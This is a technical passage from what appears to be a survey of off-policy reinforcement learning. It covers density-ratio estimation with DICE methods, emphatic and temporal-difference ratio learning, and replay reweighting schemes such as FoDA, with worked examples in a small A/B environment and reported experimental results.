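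This calculation needs the advantage of both actions in every round. In the version that Peng and colleagues use with ordinary value critics, the buffer holds a label only for the action that the policy took. An action has an advantage of 0 over itself, so the labels for "stay" and "back" in B would both be 0, and the next policy would choose each with probability 1/2. The theory excludes this case by assuming that a coverage coefficient, the maximum of d^{π*}(s)/d^D(s,a), is finite. This requires the buffer to contain every action in every state that the optimal policy visits, which is a stronger requirement than covering only the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits.

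Their theorem covers finite action sets and assumes a limit on how fast the policy changes. It bounds the average loss over T rounds when the buffer at round t holds the most recent t^ζ rounds, with ζ between 0 and 1. A longer window reduces sampling error, which falls as T^{−ζ/2}, but increases drift, the difference between the stored advantages and the current ones, which falls as T^{ζ−1}. Both errors fall at the same rate, T^{−1/3}, when ζ = 2/3, which gives a window of 100 rounds at round 1,000. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many rounds. Older data therefore still adds error in the proof, even though the ideal objective weights all past rounds equally.

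The loss also has a floor that more rounds don't remove. Part of it comes from the randomness that the method deliberately keeps in the policy. The rest is 2√C/(1−γ) times the combined error of the critic and of the regression on stored advantages, where C is the coverage coefficient above. Using old samples in the objective doesn't remove the dependence on coverage or on the critic's quality.

In experiments with ten random seeds per task, RDA2C scored higher than PPO on six of eight simulated control tasks and eight of twelve Atari games. The average improvement on the control tasks, where the two methods had matching network sizes and training settings, was 49.5 per cent. The Atari comparison is less controlled, because RDA2C used separate image-processing networks for its policy and its critic while PPO shared one. Against soft actor-critic, which already trains its critic from a large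 replay buffer, the average difference on the control tasks was only 0.64 per cent (95 per cent interval −2.80 to 4.06).

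## Estimating the density ratio and reweighting stored data

Some of the guarantees above require the density ratio w(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a), or at least a set of candidates that contains it. A program can estimate the denominator by counting how often a pair occurs in its buffer. To estimate the numerator, which is how often the target policy would visit that pair, it must either run the policy or infer the frequency from stored transitions.

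### Weighting whole runs

The oldest approach, importance sampling, weights each stored run by the product of its action ratios. The variance of this product grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the fair-coin policy collected the data in the A/B environment and the target policy is "stay", only about one run in a million still has a nonzero weight after twenty decisions in B.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu et al., 2018) gives an example in which this variance is avoidable. The states lie on a circle, and each action moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability ρ, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with probability ρ. By symmetry, both policies spend equal time in every state in the long run, so the weight for a stored pair is just the target policy's probability of its action divided by the behaviour policy's.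 With ρ = 0.6, that weight is 0.67 for a clockwise step and 1.5 for an anticlockwise one, and its variance is 0.17. The product of the same ratios over 100 steps has a variance of about 5 million.

The average reward depends only on how often each pair occurs, so one weight per pair is enough.

### An equation for the ratio

For a fixed policy, the flow equation gives the occupancy of each pair (s′,a′):

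d^π(s′,a′) = (1−γ) μ₀(s′) π(a′|s′) + γ π(a′|s′) Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d^π(s,a)

Multiply both sides by any function g(s′,a′) and add up over all pairs. The left side becomes the average of g under d^π. On the right, the first term becomes 1−γ times the average of g at the start of a run. The second becomes γ times the average, again under d^π, of g one step later. Write g(s′,π) for the average of g over the target policy's actions in s′, move the last term to the left, and replace d^π by w × d^D:

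E_D[ w(s,a) (g(s,a) − γ g(s′,π)) ] = (1−γ) E₀[ g(s₀,π) ]

Here E_D is an average over the buffer and E₀ is an average over starting states. The program can estimate both sides from stored transitions, starting states and the target policy's action probabilities. Each test function g gives one equation. For example, setting g to 1 everywhere requires the weights to average 1 over the buffer. If the buffer covers the target policy, only the true ratio satisfies the equation for every g, because the flow equation has only one solution.

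In the fair-coin data, each of the three pairs makes up a third of the buffer. Let g take the values x, y and z on (A,go), (B,stay) and (B,back). With the weights 0.3, 2.7 and 0 from the earlier table, the left side is

⅓ [0.3(x − 0.9y) + 2.7(y − 0.9y) + 0 × (z − 0.9x)] = 0.1x

which equals the right side, since every run starts at (A,go). The terms in y cancel whatever y is. A program that didn't know the weights could find them by requiring the coefficients of x, y and z to match, which gives three equations for three unknowns.

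These weights make the data less informative. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which shows that a thousand stored transitions are equivalent here to roughly 407 equally weighted ones. Most of the loss comes from (B,back), which makes up a third of the data but gets zero weight because "stay" never visits it.

The most important test function g is the target policy's own Q-function. With this choice, g(s,a) − γ g(s′,π) averages to the reward, so the equation requires the weighted average reward to equal (1−γ)J(π). Weights that satisfy the equation for this g give the right return even if they are wrong elsewhere. In the example, the action ratios alone satisfy it for "stay" because they remove the only rewarded pair, although they give A too much weight.

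### Solving the equation with DICE

A large environment has too many test functions to try one by one, so Liu, Tang and colleagues train two models against each other. One outputs weights, and the other is trained to find the test function with the largest violation under those weights. If the test functions come from a kernel space, a set of smooth functions built from a measure of similarity between states, the largest violation has an exact formula and the second model is unnecessary. They also show that the estimated return is accurate if the largest violation is small and the test functions include the true value function.

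Their method learns only the state factor of the ratio and multiplies it by the action ratio, so it needs to know the behaviour policy. The data in a replay buffer come from thousands of behaviour policies, and the program may not have recorded their action probabilities. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation and is now the name of a family of methods.

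The derivation starts from a simple fact: ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. Let m be a pair's frequency in the buffer and n its occupancy under the target policy. The function x(s,a) that minimises

½ E_D[x²] − E_{d^π}[x]

is then the density ratio. The second average requires data from the target policy, which the program doesn't have. So Nachum and colleagues write x(s,a) as ν(s,a) minus γ times the expected value of ν(s′,π), where ν is a new function to be learned. By the flow equation, with ν as the test function, the second average becomes (1−γ)E₀[ν(s₀,π)], which requires only starting states.

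In the A/B example, the best ν is 24.6 at (A,go), 27 at (B,stay) and 22.14 at (B,back). Subtracting 0.9 times the value of ν at the next pair gives the correct weights, 24.6 − 24.3 = 0.3, 27 − 24.3 = 2.7 and 22.14 − 22.14 = 0. The function ν is the Q-function that "stay" would have if the reward for each pair were that pair's weight.

One difficulty remains in environments with random transitions. The objective squares an expected value, but each stored transition shows only one next state, and squaring a single noisy value adds its variance to the result. Nachum and colleagues avoid this with the identity ½u² = max_ζ (uζ − ½ζ²), which introduces a second function ζ(s,a). The problem becomes

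min over ν, max over ζ: E_D[ ζ(s,a) (ν(s,a) − γ ν(s′,π)) − ½ ζ(s,a)² ] − (1−γ) E₀[ν(s₀,π)]

Now ν enters only linearly, so single samples give unbiased gradients. ν corresponds to the test function in the estimating equation, and ζ corresponds to the weight. At the solution, ζ is the density ratio.

With tables or linear models, the objective is convex in ν and concave in ζ, which makes convergence guarantees possible. With two neural networks, the objective loses this structure, and training can cycle or settle on poor weights. In 2019, Nachum and colleagues reported consistent and often large gains in accuracy over earlier ratio methods. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) used DualDICE as a baseline and found some negative estimated ratios, which no true density ratio can have. As a safeguard, it divided the weights by their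 sum to keep their overall scale correct, although this doesn't remove the negative ones.

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, apply a related method to newly collected data. Their program runs many simulated environments in parallel for a few steps at a time. The current policy chooses every action in a batch, but earlier policies influenced the states where these short runs begin. A network with only positive outputs estimates the ratio for these initial states. The program then clips the weights to a fixed range and rescales them to average 1. Clipping limits variance but adds some bias, which their analysis includes as a separate error term.

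### When the ratio loses its state factor

DICE methods can also search for a good policy. OptiDICE, from 2021, solves the linear programme for the best occupancy with an added penalty:

maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) − α D_f(d‖d^D), subject to the flow equation

The penalty D_f averages a convex function f of the density ratio over the buffer, so it discourages occupancies far from the data. The dual problem has one unknown ν(s) per state. Its solution determines the ratio at each state-action pair through r + γν(s′) − ν(s), which acts like an advantage. The policy then learns to imitate the stored actions in proportion to their ratios.

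This method lagged behind other offline methods in large environments. Later versions improved it with semi-gradients, which means that when the program updates ν(s), it treats the next state's value as a fixed target, as fitted Q-iteration does. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this changes what the method estimates. In a simplified version that they call SemiDICE, each state's ν(s) solves its own small minimisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

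Σ_a π_D(a|s) w(s,a) = 1 in every state

A true density ratio doesn't have this property unless the two policies visit each state equally often. SemiDICE's w is only the action factor π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), without the state factor. For "stay" in the fair-coin data, SemiDICE's weights would be 1, 2 and 0. If every step in A had a safety cost of 1, these weights would give "stay" an average cost of 0.33 instead of the true 0.1.

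The policies can still be better. If the best occupancy avoids a state, the full ratio may be zero for every action there, and the policy then learns nothing from imitation about how to act in that state. The action factor averages 1 in every stored state, so every stored state contributes to training. Kim and colleagues offer this as one explanation for SemiDICE's advantage in large environments. They found no significant difference between well-tuned versions in small random environments, where sparse data matter less. Improving a policy can therefore require different weights from estimating its occupancy.

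A program with a safety limit needs both, since it has to estimate the cost of the policy it is learning. Kim and colleagues' repair, CORSDICE, keeps the action factor from SemiDICE and solves a second convex problem for the state factor, so that the product satisfies the flow equation. The following root-mean-square errors are for the estimated returns of SemiDICE policies on three simulated locomotion tasks:

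| Weights | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action factor only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With CORSDICE's state factor | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| Liu, Tang and colleagues' method | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to DualDICE because it requires an explicit policy, while SemiDICE produces only weights, from which an extra step must extract a policy. Still, the first two rows differ only in the state factor, and adding it cut the error by 70 to 92 per cent.

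In the main comparison, on 38 tasks with a cost limit, CORSDICE was the only method that stayed within the limit on every task. Its average normalised returns in the three groups of tasks were 0.40, 0.54 and 0.62, compared with 0.35, 0.49 and 0.45 for imitating only the safe runs in the data. Some other methods had higher returns but broke the limit.

*SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) keeps the flow equation but changes the objective. It trains a policy to visit all states as evenly as possible, in preparation for tasks whose rewards are still unknown. The measure of evenness is the entropy of the policy's state occupancy, −Σ d(s) log d(s). Earlier methods estimated this entropy from states in the replay buffer, so they measured the buffer's entropy instead of the policy's. The state entropy is 0.33 for "stay" and 0.69 for "back", but the buffer that is half "stay" and half "back" gives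 0.62 whichever policy one evaluates.

SEMDICE maximises the entropy of the occupancy, minus a penalty for departing from the buffer. The dual is a single convex minimisation, with no opposing model, over ν and a second function μ(s) that acts as a reward for rarely visited states. The first version of the objective contained a sum of exponentials that could make gradients explode. Lee and colleagues replace the sum with its logarithm and prove that this shifts ν and μ only by constants, which cancel in the ratio. In random environments, the practical version still minimises an upper bound on the intended objective, because it uses one sampled next state inside a convex function. In their experiments, SEMDICE reached higher state entropy than the baselines and adapted to later tasks faster than other entropy-based methods.

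### Pairs that the buffer lacks

All these methods assume that the buffer covers the policy they evaluate or learn. *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that without coverage the ratio can be arbitrarily large. A penalty on the ratio doesn't solve this, because it applies only to stored state-action pairs.

The method mixes the buffer distribution with an artificial distribution μ, which pairs each stored state with actions unlike any recorded there. The buffer has weight ζ in the mixture and μ has weight 1−ζ, so every sampled pair has positive density. The method also requires the learned occupancy of an unseen pair to be at most ε × μ(s,a). Its ratio to the mixture density therefore can't exceed ε/(1−ζ), which is 2 when ζ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2.

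The rewards and next states of these invented pairs are unknown, so a fitted model estimates their advantage. Training lowers any estimate above a ceiling, which makes the method a form of pessimism. It limits how much the policy can depend on guesses, but it can't show that an untried action is good. The invented pairs also use only stored states, so they don't cover states missing from the buffer. Cen and colleagues report that performance stayed high with only 1 per cent of the runs in some difficult offline datasets.

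### Ratios from temporal differences

Another group of methods learns the ratio one transition at a time. *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation* (Hallak and Mannor, 2017) shows the effect of using the wrong state frequencies with an example of a hundred states in a line, where each state in the right half gives a reward of 1. The behaviour policy moves left with probability 0.51, and the target policy moves right with probability 0.51. Their action probabilities differ by only two percentage points, but over a long run the two policies spend most of their time in opposite halves. At γ = 0.99, the target policy's true values range from 0.21 at the left end to 99.97 at the right. A model with a single constant value converges to 11.92 under the behaviour policy's frequencies and to 88.08 under the target policy's.

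Their method keeps an estimate c(s) of the state factor, here the ratio of long-run frequencies. After a transition from s to s′, it moves c(s′) a small step towards

[π(a|s)/π_D(a|s)] × c(s)

This update resembles an ordinary value update in reverse, because it passes visit frequency forward from the current state to the next instead of passing information back from the next state to the current one.

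With the fair-coin data and the target policy "stay", the only way into A is "back", which has an action ratio of 0, so c(A) falls to 0. Half the arrivals in B come from A and half from "stay", which has an action ratio of 2. The average update target for c(B) is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 2c(B) = c(B). Every value of c(B) is a fixed point, so the update determines the ratio only up to a constant factor. Hallak and Mannor fix the scale by forcing the estimates to average 1 over the data, which gives c(B) = 1.5.

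This normalisation is hard to combine with a neural network. Gelada and Bellemare remove the need for it by adding a discount β, so the target becomes

β × [π(a|s)/π_D(a|s)] × c(s) + (1−β)

At β = 0.9, c(A) is now 0.1, and c(B) solves c(B) = 0.9 × (0.05 + c(B)) + 0.1, which gives 1.45. Their average, weighted by how often each state occurs in the data, is 1. These ratios are for an occupancy that restarts from the buffer's states, as in van der Laan and Kallus, so they differ slightly from the ratios for runs that start in A. With a linear model, the update provably converges if β is small enough.

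They tested the method on Atari games with data from a policy that always acted at random, so the data differed greatly from the learned policy's own. Multiplying the training loss by the estimated ratios made performance worse, probably because the gradients became noisier. They therefore used the ratios as sampling priorities, which has the same effect on average. With these priorities, many transitions were rarely or never drawn, so they enlarged the buffer to 10 million frames to limit overfitting. The ratio network had to train on uniformly drawn transitions because prioritized sampling made it unstable.

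Over three training runs per game, scores were higher than with uniform sampling in Seaquest, Breakout and Pong, about the same in Asterix and slightly lower in Space Invaders. Learning the ratios without using them made no difference in most games, so the gains probably came from the reweighting. In Pong, the average predicted ratio along the learned policy's own games fell steadily as β rose. Accurate ratios should be high there, so the network's predictions seem to have drifted towards zero. The policy also scored worse at β = 0.9999.

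### Emphatic weights

Emphatic temporal-difference learning reaches similar weights without a model of the ratio. It keeps a single number, the follow-on trace, which in scaled form follows the rule

F_t = (1−β) + β × [π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1})/π_D(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1})] × F_{t−1}

and multiplies each value update by F_t. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that this makes learning with linear models stable under general off-policy training. In the A/B example, the average of F_t is 0.1 when the program is in A and 1.45 when it is in B, exactly as with the discounted ratios. Hallak and Mannor describe the trace as a one-step estimate of the ratio that starts from a guess of 1 everywhere.

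The individual values are much less reliable than the averages. Each "stay" has a probability of one half and multiplies most of the trace by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Ten stays in a row happen about once in a thousand tries and multiply it by 357. The contribution of k stays to the average of F² grows in proportion to (1.8²/2)^k = 1.62^k, so the variance is infinite. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) warns of infinite variance in general and suggests learning the trace's expected value in each state instead. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) tried this in a five-state environment where the noisy trace had given emphatic learning a higher error than ordinary learning. The variance fell, but learning an expected value for each state still requires fitting a model of the ratio.

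Zhang and Whiteson (2021), in *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control*, instead compute the trace from only a fixed number of past steps. This keeps the variance finite and allowed them to give the first finite-sample analysis of an emphatic method. With a limit of ten steps in the A/B example, the trace never exceeds about 80, but its average in B drops from 1.45 to 0.98, a considerable bias. Including the action ratio, (B,stay) then has about 20 times the weight of (A,go), when it should have 29 times. Truncation still stabilises learning, because any ratio above 2 stops the shared-parameter model from diverging on these data.

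Hallak and Mannor tested their method and a variant that learns the logarithm of the ratio on four tasks. At least one of the two beat emphatic learning on each task. They tuned each method's settings for its best result and averaged over ten runs. The advantage was largest on the line of states, where the two policies' frequencies differ most and the logarithm of the ratio is linear in position.

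### Comparing recent data with old data

A program that still interacts with its environment has another source of information, because its latest transitions come from policies close to the current one. Sinha, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, keep a small "fast" buffer of recent transitions next to the usual large "slow" one. At each step, the program:

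1. stores the new transition in both buffers;
2. trains a network to tell samples from the two apart;
3. converts the network's output into a weight for each pair drawn from the slow buffer;
4. fits the Q-values with those weights.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from the fast and slow buffers can estimate the density ratio. If a state-action pair makes up 3 per cent of the fast buffer and 1 per cent of the slow one, the best classifier gives a 75 per cent probability that a copy of the pair came from the fast buffer. The odds, 0.75/0.25, equal the density ratio, 3. This method requires no action probabilities and no flow equation.

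The method estimates the density ratio only approximately, because the numerator is the undiscounted frequency of pairs in recent data, to which several policies may have contributed. With DQN's schedule of one update every four steps, a fast buffer of 10,000 transitions spans 2,500 successive policies. A smaller fast buffer holds more recent data, but the network can memorise its transitions more easily, and then gives them too much weight and similar older ones too little. Sinha and colleagues counter this with a temperature that pulls the weights closer together. The method also can't evaluate a policy that has never run, so it doesn't apply to a fixed offline dataset.

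Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, also use recent data as a stand-in for the current policy's. They limit the policy's updates by penalizing the difference between the recent and stored state distributions, rather than changing the weights. They were motivated by an experiment in which training got worse the longer transitions were held back before use. Such a delay makes all the data old, though, and uniform sampling from the whole buffer, which mixes old and new data, did best in that comparison.

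### Fitting values for the next policy

Reweighting towards the current policy may still aim at the wrong distribution. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight Distribution Adjustment for Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the program uses new Q-values to choose its next policy, so the values should be accurate where the next policy goes. Let Q_k and π_k be the current values and policy, and let T Q_k be the Bellman targets from which the program fits Q_{k+1} under some distribution d. They bound the next policy's loss by

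J(π*) − J(π_{k+1}) ≤ 2/(1−γ) × [ E_d|Q_{k+1} − T Q_k| + 2L·W(d,h) + E_h|Q* − T Q_k| ]

The first term is the regression error, which training reduces directly, and the last is the error in the targets. In the middle term, L limits how quickly Q-values change between nearby state-action pairs, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the training distribution d and a hybrid distribution h. The hybrid draws its states from the next policy's occupancy, and draws half its actions in each state from the next policy and half from the optimal one. The middle term is zero when d = h.

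Chen and colleagues can't sample the optimal policy's actions, so they drop that half of the hybrid and use the next policy's occupancy alone. The bound doesn't prove their claim that this is the best training distribution. If the next policy in the A/B environment is "stay", the hybrid puts a weight of 0.45 on (B,back), the better action in B, while the occupancy of "stay" puts none there. The definition is also circular, because the next policy depends on the fit and the fit depends on the next policy's distribution. In the shared-parameter A/B model, which kept alternating between "stay" and "back", no deterministic policy satisfies the definition.

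One experiment compared training on three distributions: the replay buffer's, the current policy's and the next policy's. The agent had to move through a maze from the top-left corner to an exit at the bottom right, with a penalty for every step and a reward at the exit. The maze was small enough to simulate both policies. Averaged over six runs, learning was fastest with the next policy's distribution and slowest with the buffer's.

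In larger tasks the next policy hasn't run yet, so its distribution has to be predicted. The prediction assumes that the next policy multiplies each current action probability by exp(Q_k(s,a)/κ) and rescales, where a larger κ means a smaller change. To first order, the frequency of a pair at step t then changes by the factor

1 + (1/κ) × E[ Σ_{i≤t} A_k(s_i,a_i) | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

where A_k is the advantage. A pair becomes more frequent if the actions that lead to it, including its own, have positive advantages.

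For the fair-coin policy, going back has an advantage of 0.345 and staying has one of −0.345. With κ = 1, the rule multiplies the occupancy of (B,stay) by 0.55, that of (B,back) by 1.24 and that of (A,go) by 1.18. The occupancy of (A,go) rises even though "go" has no advantage, because going back more often leads to A more often. The rule predicts occupancies of 0.446, 0.170 and 0.384 for go, stay and back. Solving the flow equation exactly for the new policy gives 0.437, 0.188 and 0.375. The prediction removes about 85 per cent of the gap between the old and new occupancies, measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

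The practical method, FoDA, multiplies two weights for each stored transition. One is Sinha and colleagues' classifier weight, which moves the buffer towards the current policy. The other is 1 + ηΔ, where

Δ = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s₀)

estimates the summed advantages. All the intermediate values V cancel, so the program only has to store each run's reward total and first state with the transition. The cancellation ignores discounting, although the program trains V with a discount. The rewards also come from the old run that happened to reach the pair, while the formula calls for an average over the current policy's runs. The program rescales η in every batch, so the size of the adjustment is a matter of tuning.

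In the maze, Chen and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the adjusted distribution and the next policy's actual one. After 20 of 100 training rounds, when the policy was changing quickly, this distance was 75 per cent smaller than the distance from the current policy's distribution to the next policy's, and 96 per cent smaller than the distance from the buffer's. After 80 rounds, it was 48.6 and 87.3 per cent smaller, respectively.

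They then added FoDA to soft actor-critic and compared it with uniform sampling, with the classifier weights alone, and with ReMERN and ReMERT, two earlier methods that also target the current policy's distribution. They tested on six DeepMind Control tasks and six MuJoCo locomotion tasks, with five runs and two million steps each, and on robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. FoDA learned faster and reached higher returns on the six DeepMind Control tasks. On MuJoCo, where the older methods already did well, it was clearly better on only some tasks. Changing the main setting from 5 to 15 made little difference on the two tasks they tried.

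FoDA includes the classifier weights, so comparing it with those weights alone shows the effect of the new factor, but not why it helps. Δ is high for transitions from runs that earned more reward than the program predicted, and training more on successful runs might improve learning even if it didn't bring the data closer to the next policy's distribution. The maze experiment supports the distribution explanation more directly, because there the program trained on the next policy's actual visits and didn't need Δ.

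## Experiments in small environments where every occupancy can be computed

When an environment has known transition probabilities and at most a few thousand states, researchers can solve the flow equation exactly for any policy. They can also calculate each Bellman target as an exact average over next states, and fit values to all state-action pairs at once with any weights they choose. This removes sampling noise and includes every pair in the data, so two runs can differ only in their weights. A second experiment can then add the noise back to measure how much the results depend on it.

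### Exact and sampled fitting in eight environments

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses eight such environments. Four are grids of 16 × 16 or 64 × 64 squares with random walls, where the agent moves in an unintended direction 5 per cent of the time. In some grids the network receives the agent's coordinates, and in others it receives a random vector assigned to the agent's square, which makes unrelated squares easy to confuse. The other four are a row of states where one action advances the agent and the other returns it to the start, a random graph of 256 states, and coarse versions of two control tasks (swinging up a pendulum and driving a weak car up a hill).

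The experiments used three versions of fitted Q-iteration, all with networks that have two hidden layers. The exact version fits the Q-value of every state-action pair to its exact target. The sampled version draws state-action pairs from a chosen distribution and estimates their targets from sampled next states. The replay version stores the transitions it collects in a buffer and trains on samples from it, which makes it similar to DQN. Scores are fractions of the optimal policy's return.

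Divergence was rare. The largest Q-value grew to more than ten times the largest optimal one in only 0.9 per cent of the runs that used a network. Fu and colleagues knew the optimal Q-values, so they could project them onto each network's function class to see how closely the network could approximate them. With small networks, exact fitted Q-iteration often produced a much less accurate result than this projection, so bootstrapping added error beyond what the network's limited capacity made unavoidable. Large networks can fit almost any set of targets, so projecting the targets onto their function class adds little error and they behave more like tables.

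With a linear model, values can grow without limit even if every pair has some weight in the regression. The A/B model is linear, and evaluating "stay" with it diverges on uniform data. The paper wrongly rules this out in its theoretical explanation of why divergence is rare. Its argument relies on the earlier bound e/(1−γ), where e is a limit on every round's regression error. In a diverging run that error keeps growing, so no such limit exists.

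### Broad weightings win without noise

The exact version allowed a direct comparison of seven weightings:

- uniform over all pairs;
- the current policy's distribution;
- the optimal policy's distribution;
- the distribution of a policy that acts at random;
- prioritized, with weights proportional to each pair's current Bellman error;
- replay, the average distribution of all policies so far;
- the same average over only the last ten policies.

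Uniform, replay and prioritized weights gave the highest returns across network sizes. Returns also tended to be higher when the weights were spread more evenly over the state-action pairs (higher entropy). Since every run included every pair, this advantage can't come from seeing more of the environment. Fu and colleagues suggest that broad weights limit the largest error, which is the error that the Bellman operator shrinks.

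They also measured how much the training distribution changed from one round to the next, using total variation distance. The amount of change had little relation to return. Prioritized weights changed the most and still did well, while replay weights changed very little. But this measure doesn't compare the training distribution with the current policy's own distribution. A large buffer can stay almost constant between rounds while its contents differ greatly from what the current policy would produce, so the result doesn't show that the mismatch between buffer and policy is harmless.

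A related test moved the targets more slowly, only a fraction α of the way to their new values in each round. This weakens the contraction by raising its factor from γ to 1−α+αγ, for example from 0.9 to 0.99 when α = 0.1. In most cases full updates learned fastest and ended with the highest returns. Slow targets gave slightly better final results only for the two smallest networks, which had 4 and 16 units per layer.

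### On-policy weighting wins with a buffer

The ranking changed when Fu and colleagues trained from a replay buffer, using sampled transitions and a policy that had to collect its own data. The table gives average returns over five random seeds for networks with 16 and 64 units in each hidden layer.

| Weighting of the buffer | 16 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform over pairs | 0.19 | 0.25 |
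| Current policy | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Optimal policy | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Prioritized weights | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Prioritized experience replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial weights | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial sampling | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Prioritized experience replay draws transitions with large errors more often and uses importance weights to offset the change. The adversarial methods, called adversarial feature matching, are the paper's own proposal. A second model chooses weights that make the Bellman error as large as possible, while keeping the average of the Q-network's internal features close to the buffer's average. This puts more weight on state-action pairs to which the network wrongly assigns similar features.

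Weighting by the current policy multiplied the smaller network's return by 2.5 and raised the larger network's by 70 per cent. Broad weights also did best with small networks when there was no noise, so network size can't explain why the ranking differs from the exact one.

Reweighting a real buffer amplifies its sampling noise. Making the buffer uniform over state-action pairs means giving a pair stored once 1,000 times the weight of each copy of a pair stored 1,000 times. That single sample then has a large influence, while pairs missing from the buffer still have none. The exact replay weighting has no sampling noise because it averages the complete distributions of past policies, as if each policy had supplied unlimited data.

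In another experiment, Fu and colleagues separated the value of old data from the effect of how often each state-action pair appears in it. They saved the sequence of Q-functions from a normal run, repeated each regression with different training data, and measured the exact error under the current policy's distribution. Samples from the buffer gave a lower error than fresh on-policy samples, even though the buffer's distribution differed from the one used to measure the error. There were fewer fresh samples, and the network overfitted them. Too many gradient steps per sample also reduced returns. Stopping each regression at the best moment, which required knowing the true errors, gave a modest improvement.

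A buffer weighted by the current policy's distribution may therefore have two advantages, since it keeps the old samples, which limit overfitting, and corrects their proportions. The policy's own data collection probably adds to the benefit. If the program overestimates an action, it tries that action and stores the lower-than-expected result. After 100 rounds of equal size, the latest round makes up 1 per cent of the buffer, so an unweighted fit adjusts slowly. The exact version avoids this delay because it has correct targets for every action from the start. This explanation fits all three results, but the paper doesn't test it by adding noise, missing pairs and data collection one at a time.

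Chen and colleagues found buffer weighting slower than current-policy weighting in a maze, which agrees with the table. The contraction argument of van der Laan and Kallus also favours a policy's own occupancy, but for choosing a policy they give a share 1−γ of the weight to the buffer's states, paired with actions from a fixed reference policy that takes every action with positive probability. At γ = 0.9, a tenth of the weight stays spread across those states and all actions, however narrow the current policy becomes. Weighting by the current policy alone has no such minimum, which is why the A/B program alternated forever between "stay" and "back".

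The low scores for the optimal policy's distribution show a similar risk. Weighting by that distribution improves the values along the best path, but a program that hasn't yet found the path also needs to learn that its current choices are worse. Fu and colleagues could calculate the current policy's distribution because they knew the dynamics, but in larger tasks a program has to estimate it.

### Four states and a narrow range of good data

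In the four-state environment of Santos and colleagues, bootstrapping adds to an error that the data proportions cause. The model sets Q(s₁,a₁) = w and Q(s₂,a₁) = 1.25w, although a₁ is the right action in s₁ and the wrong one in s₂. The second action has a separate parameter in each state. Taking it in s₁ gives a reward of −10 and leads to s₂, where taking it again gives a reward of 30.

Santos and colleagues fitted the model first to the true optimal Q-values and then to bootstrapped targets. The outcome depends on the share of (s₁,a₁) in the data for the two linked pairs:

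| Share of (s₁,a₁) | Fitted to true values | Fitted to bootstrapped targets |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.48 | Wrong in s₁ | Wrong in s₁ |
| About 0.48 to 0.52 | Both right | Both right |
| About 0.52 to 0.65 | Wrong in s₂ | Wrong in s₂ |
| Above about 0.65 | Wrong in s₂ | Both wrong |

At a share of 0.7, w is about 49 with either kind of target. With true values as targets, the second action in s₁ keeps its correct value of 20, and the program does not choose it. With bootstrapping, the action's value is −10 plus the best fitted value in s₂, which gives −10 + 1.25 × 49, or about 51, so the program chooses it. The error at s₂ has spread to s₁, where the model could have represented the right choice.

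There may be no policy that can produce data in the required proportions. In an online version, where the factor 1.25 becomes 1.2, a program that always acts at random takes the first action in s₁ on half its visits. It reaches s₂ about half the time and takes the first action there on half of those visits. The linked pairs therefore occur in a ratio of about two to one, and the program learns the correct choice only in s₁. Artificially uniform data gave the correct choice in both states.

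When the program acted greedily 95 per cent of the time, its own choices caused the oscillation mentioned earlier. Initially, the first action in s₁ had the higher estimated value, w, so that pair filled the buffer and pushed w up. The value of the second action, −10 + 1.2w, rose too, and around episode 2,500 it overtook w and the program switched actions. The program then reached s₂ often and took the first action there, for a reward of −35. This added low targets for w and brought it down until the program switched back.

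With an unlimited buffer the swings died out, but the two actions in s₁ ended up with nearly equal estimated values, when their true values are 100.3 and 20. According to the equations, this happens only near w = 50. The program kept alternating between the actions. Smaller buffers produced larger swings and made the program switch less often. A large buffer stabilised the distribution, but not at proportions useful for fitting the model.

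### When uniform data are the safest choice

Santos and colleagues give a theoretical argument for spreading data evenly. Suppose someone must choose a data distribution μ before knowing which distribution β will matter. They measure the mismatch by the average squared density ratio, a relative of the concentrability coefficient:

L_μ(β) = Σ_{s,a} β(s,a)² / μ(s,a)

An adversary sees μ and picks β to make this sum as large as possible. For a fixed μ, the sum is convex in β, so it is largest when β puts all its weight on one pair. The sum is then 1/μ(s,a), so the adversary picks the rarest pair under μ. Minimising this worst case means making the rarest pair as common as possible, which requires giving every pair the same probability. The solution is therefore the uniform distribution, which has the maximum entropy, and its worst case equals the number of pairs.

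The proof lets the adversary choose any distribution over pairs, including those that no policy could produce. Restricting this choice can change which data are safest. In the A/B environment, uniform data have a worst case of 3 under the proposition. If β must be a discounted occupancy, their worst case is 2.46, from "stay". The buffer that is half "stay" and half "back" has 1.83 against either policy, which is within half a per cent of the best possible. In this example, a mixture of past policies is safer than uniform data because it puts its weight where policies can go.

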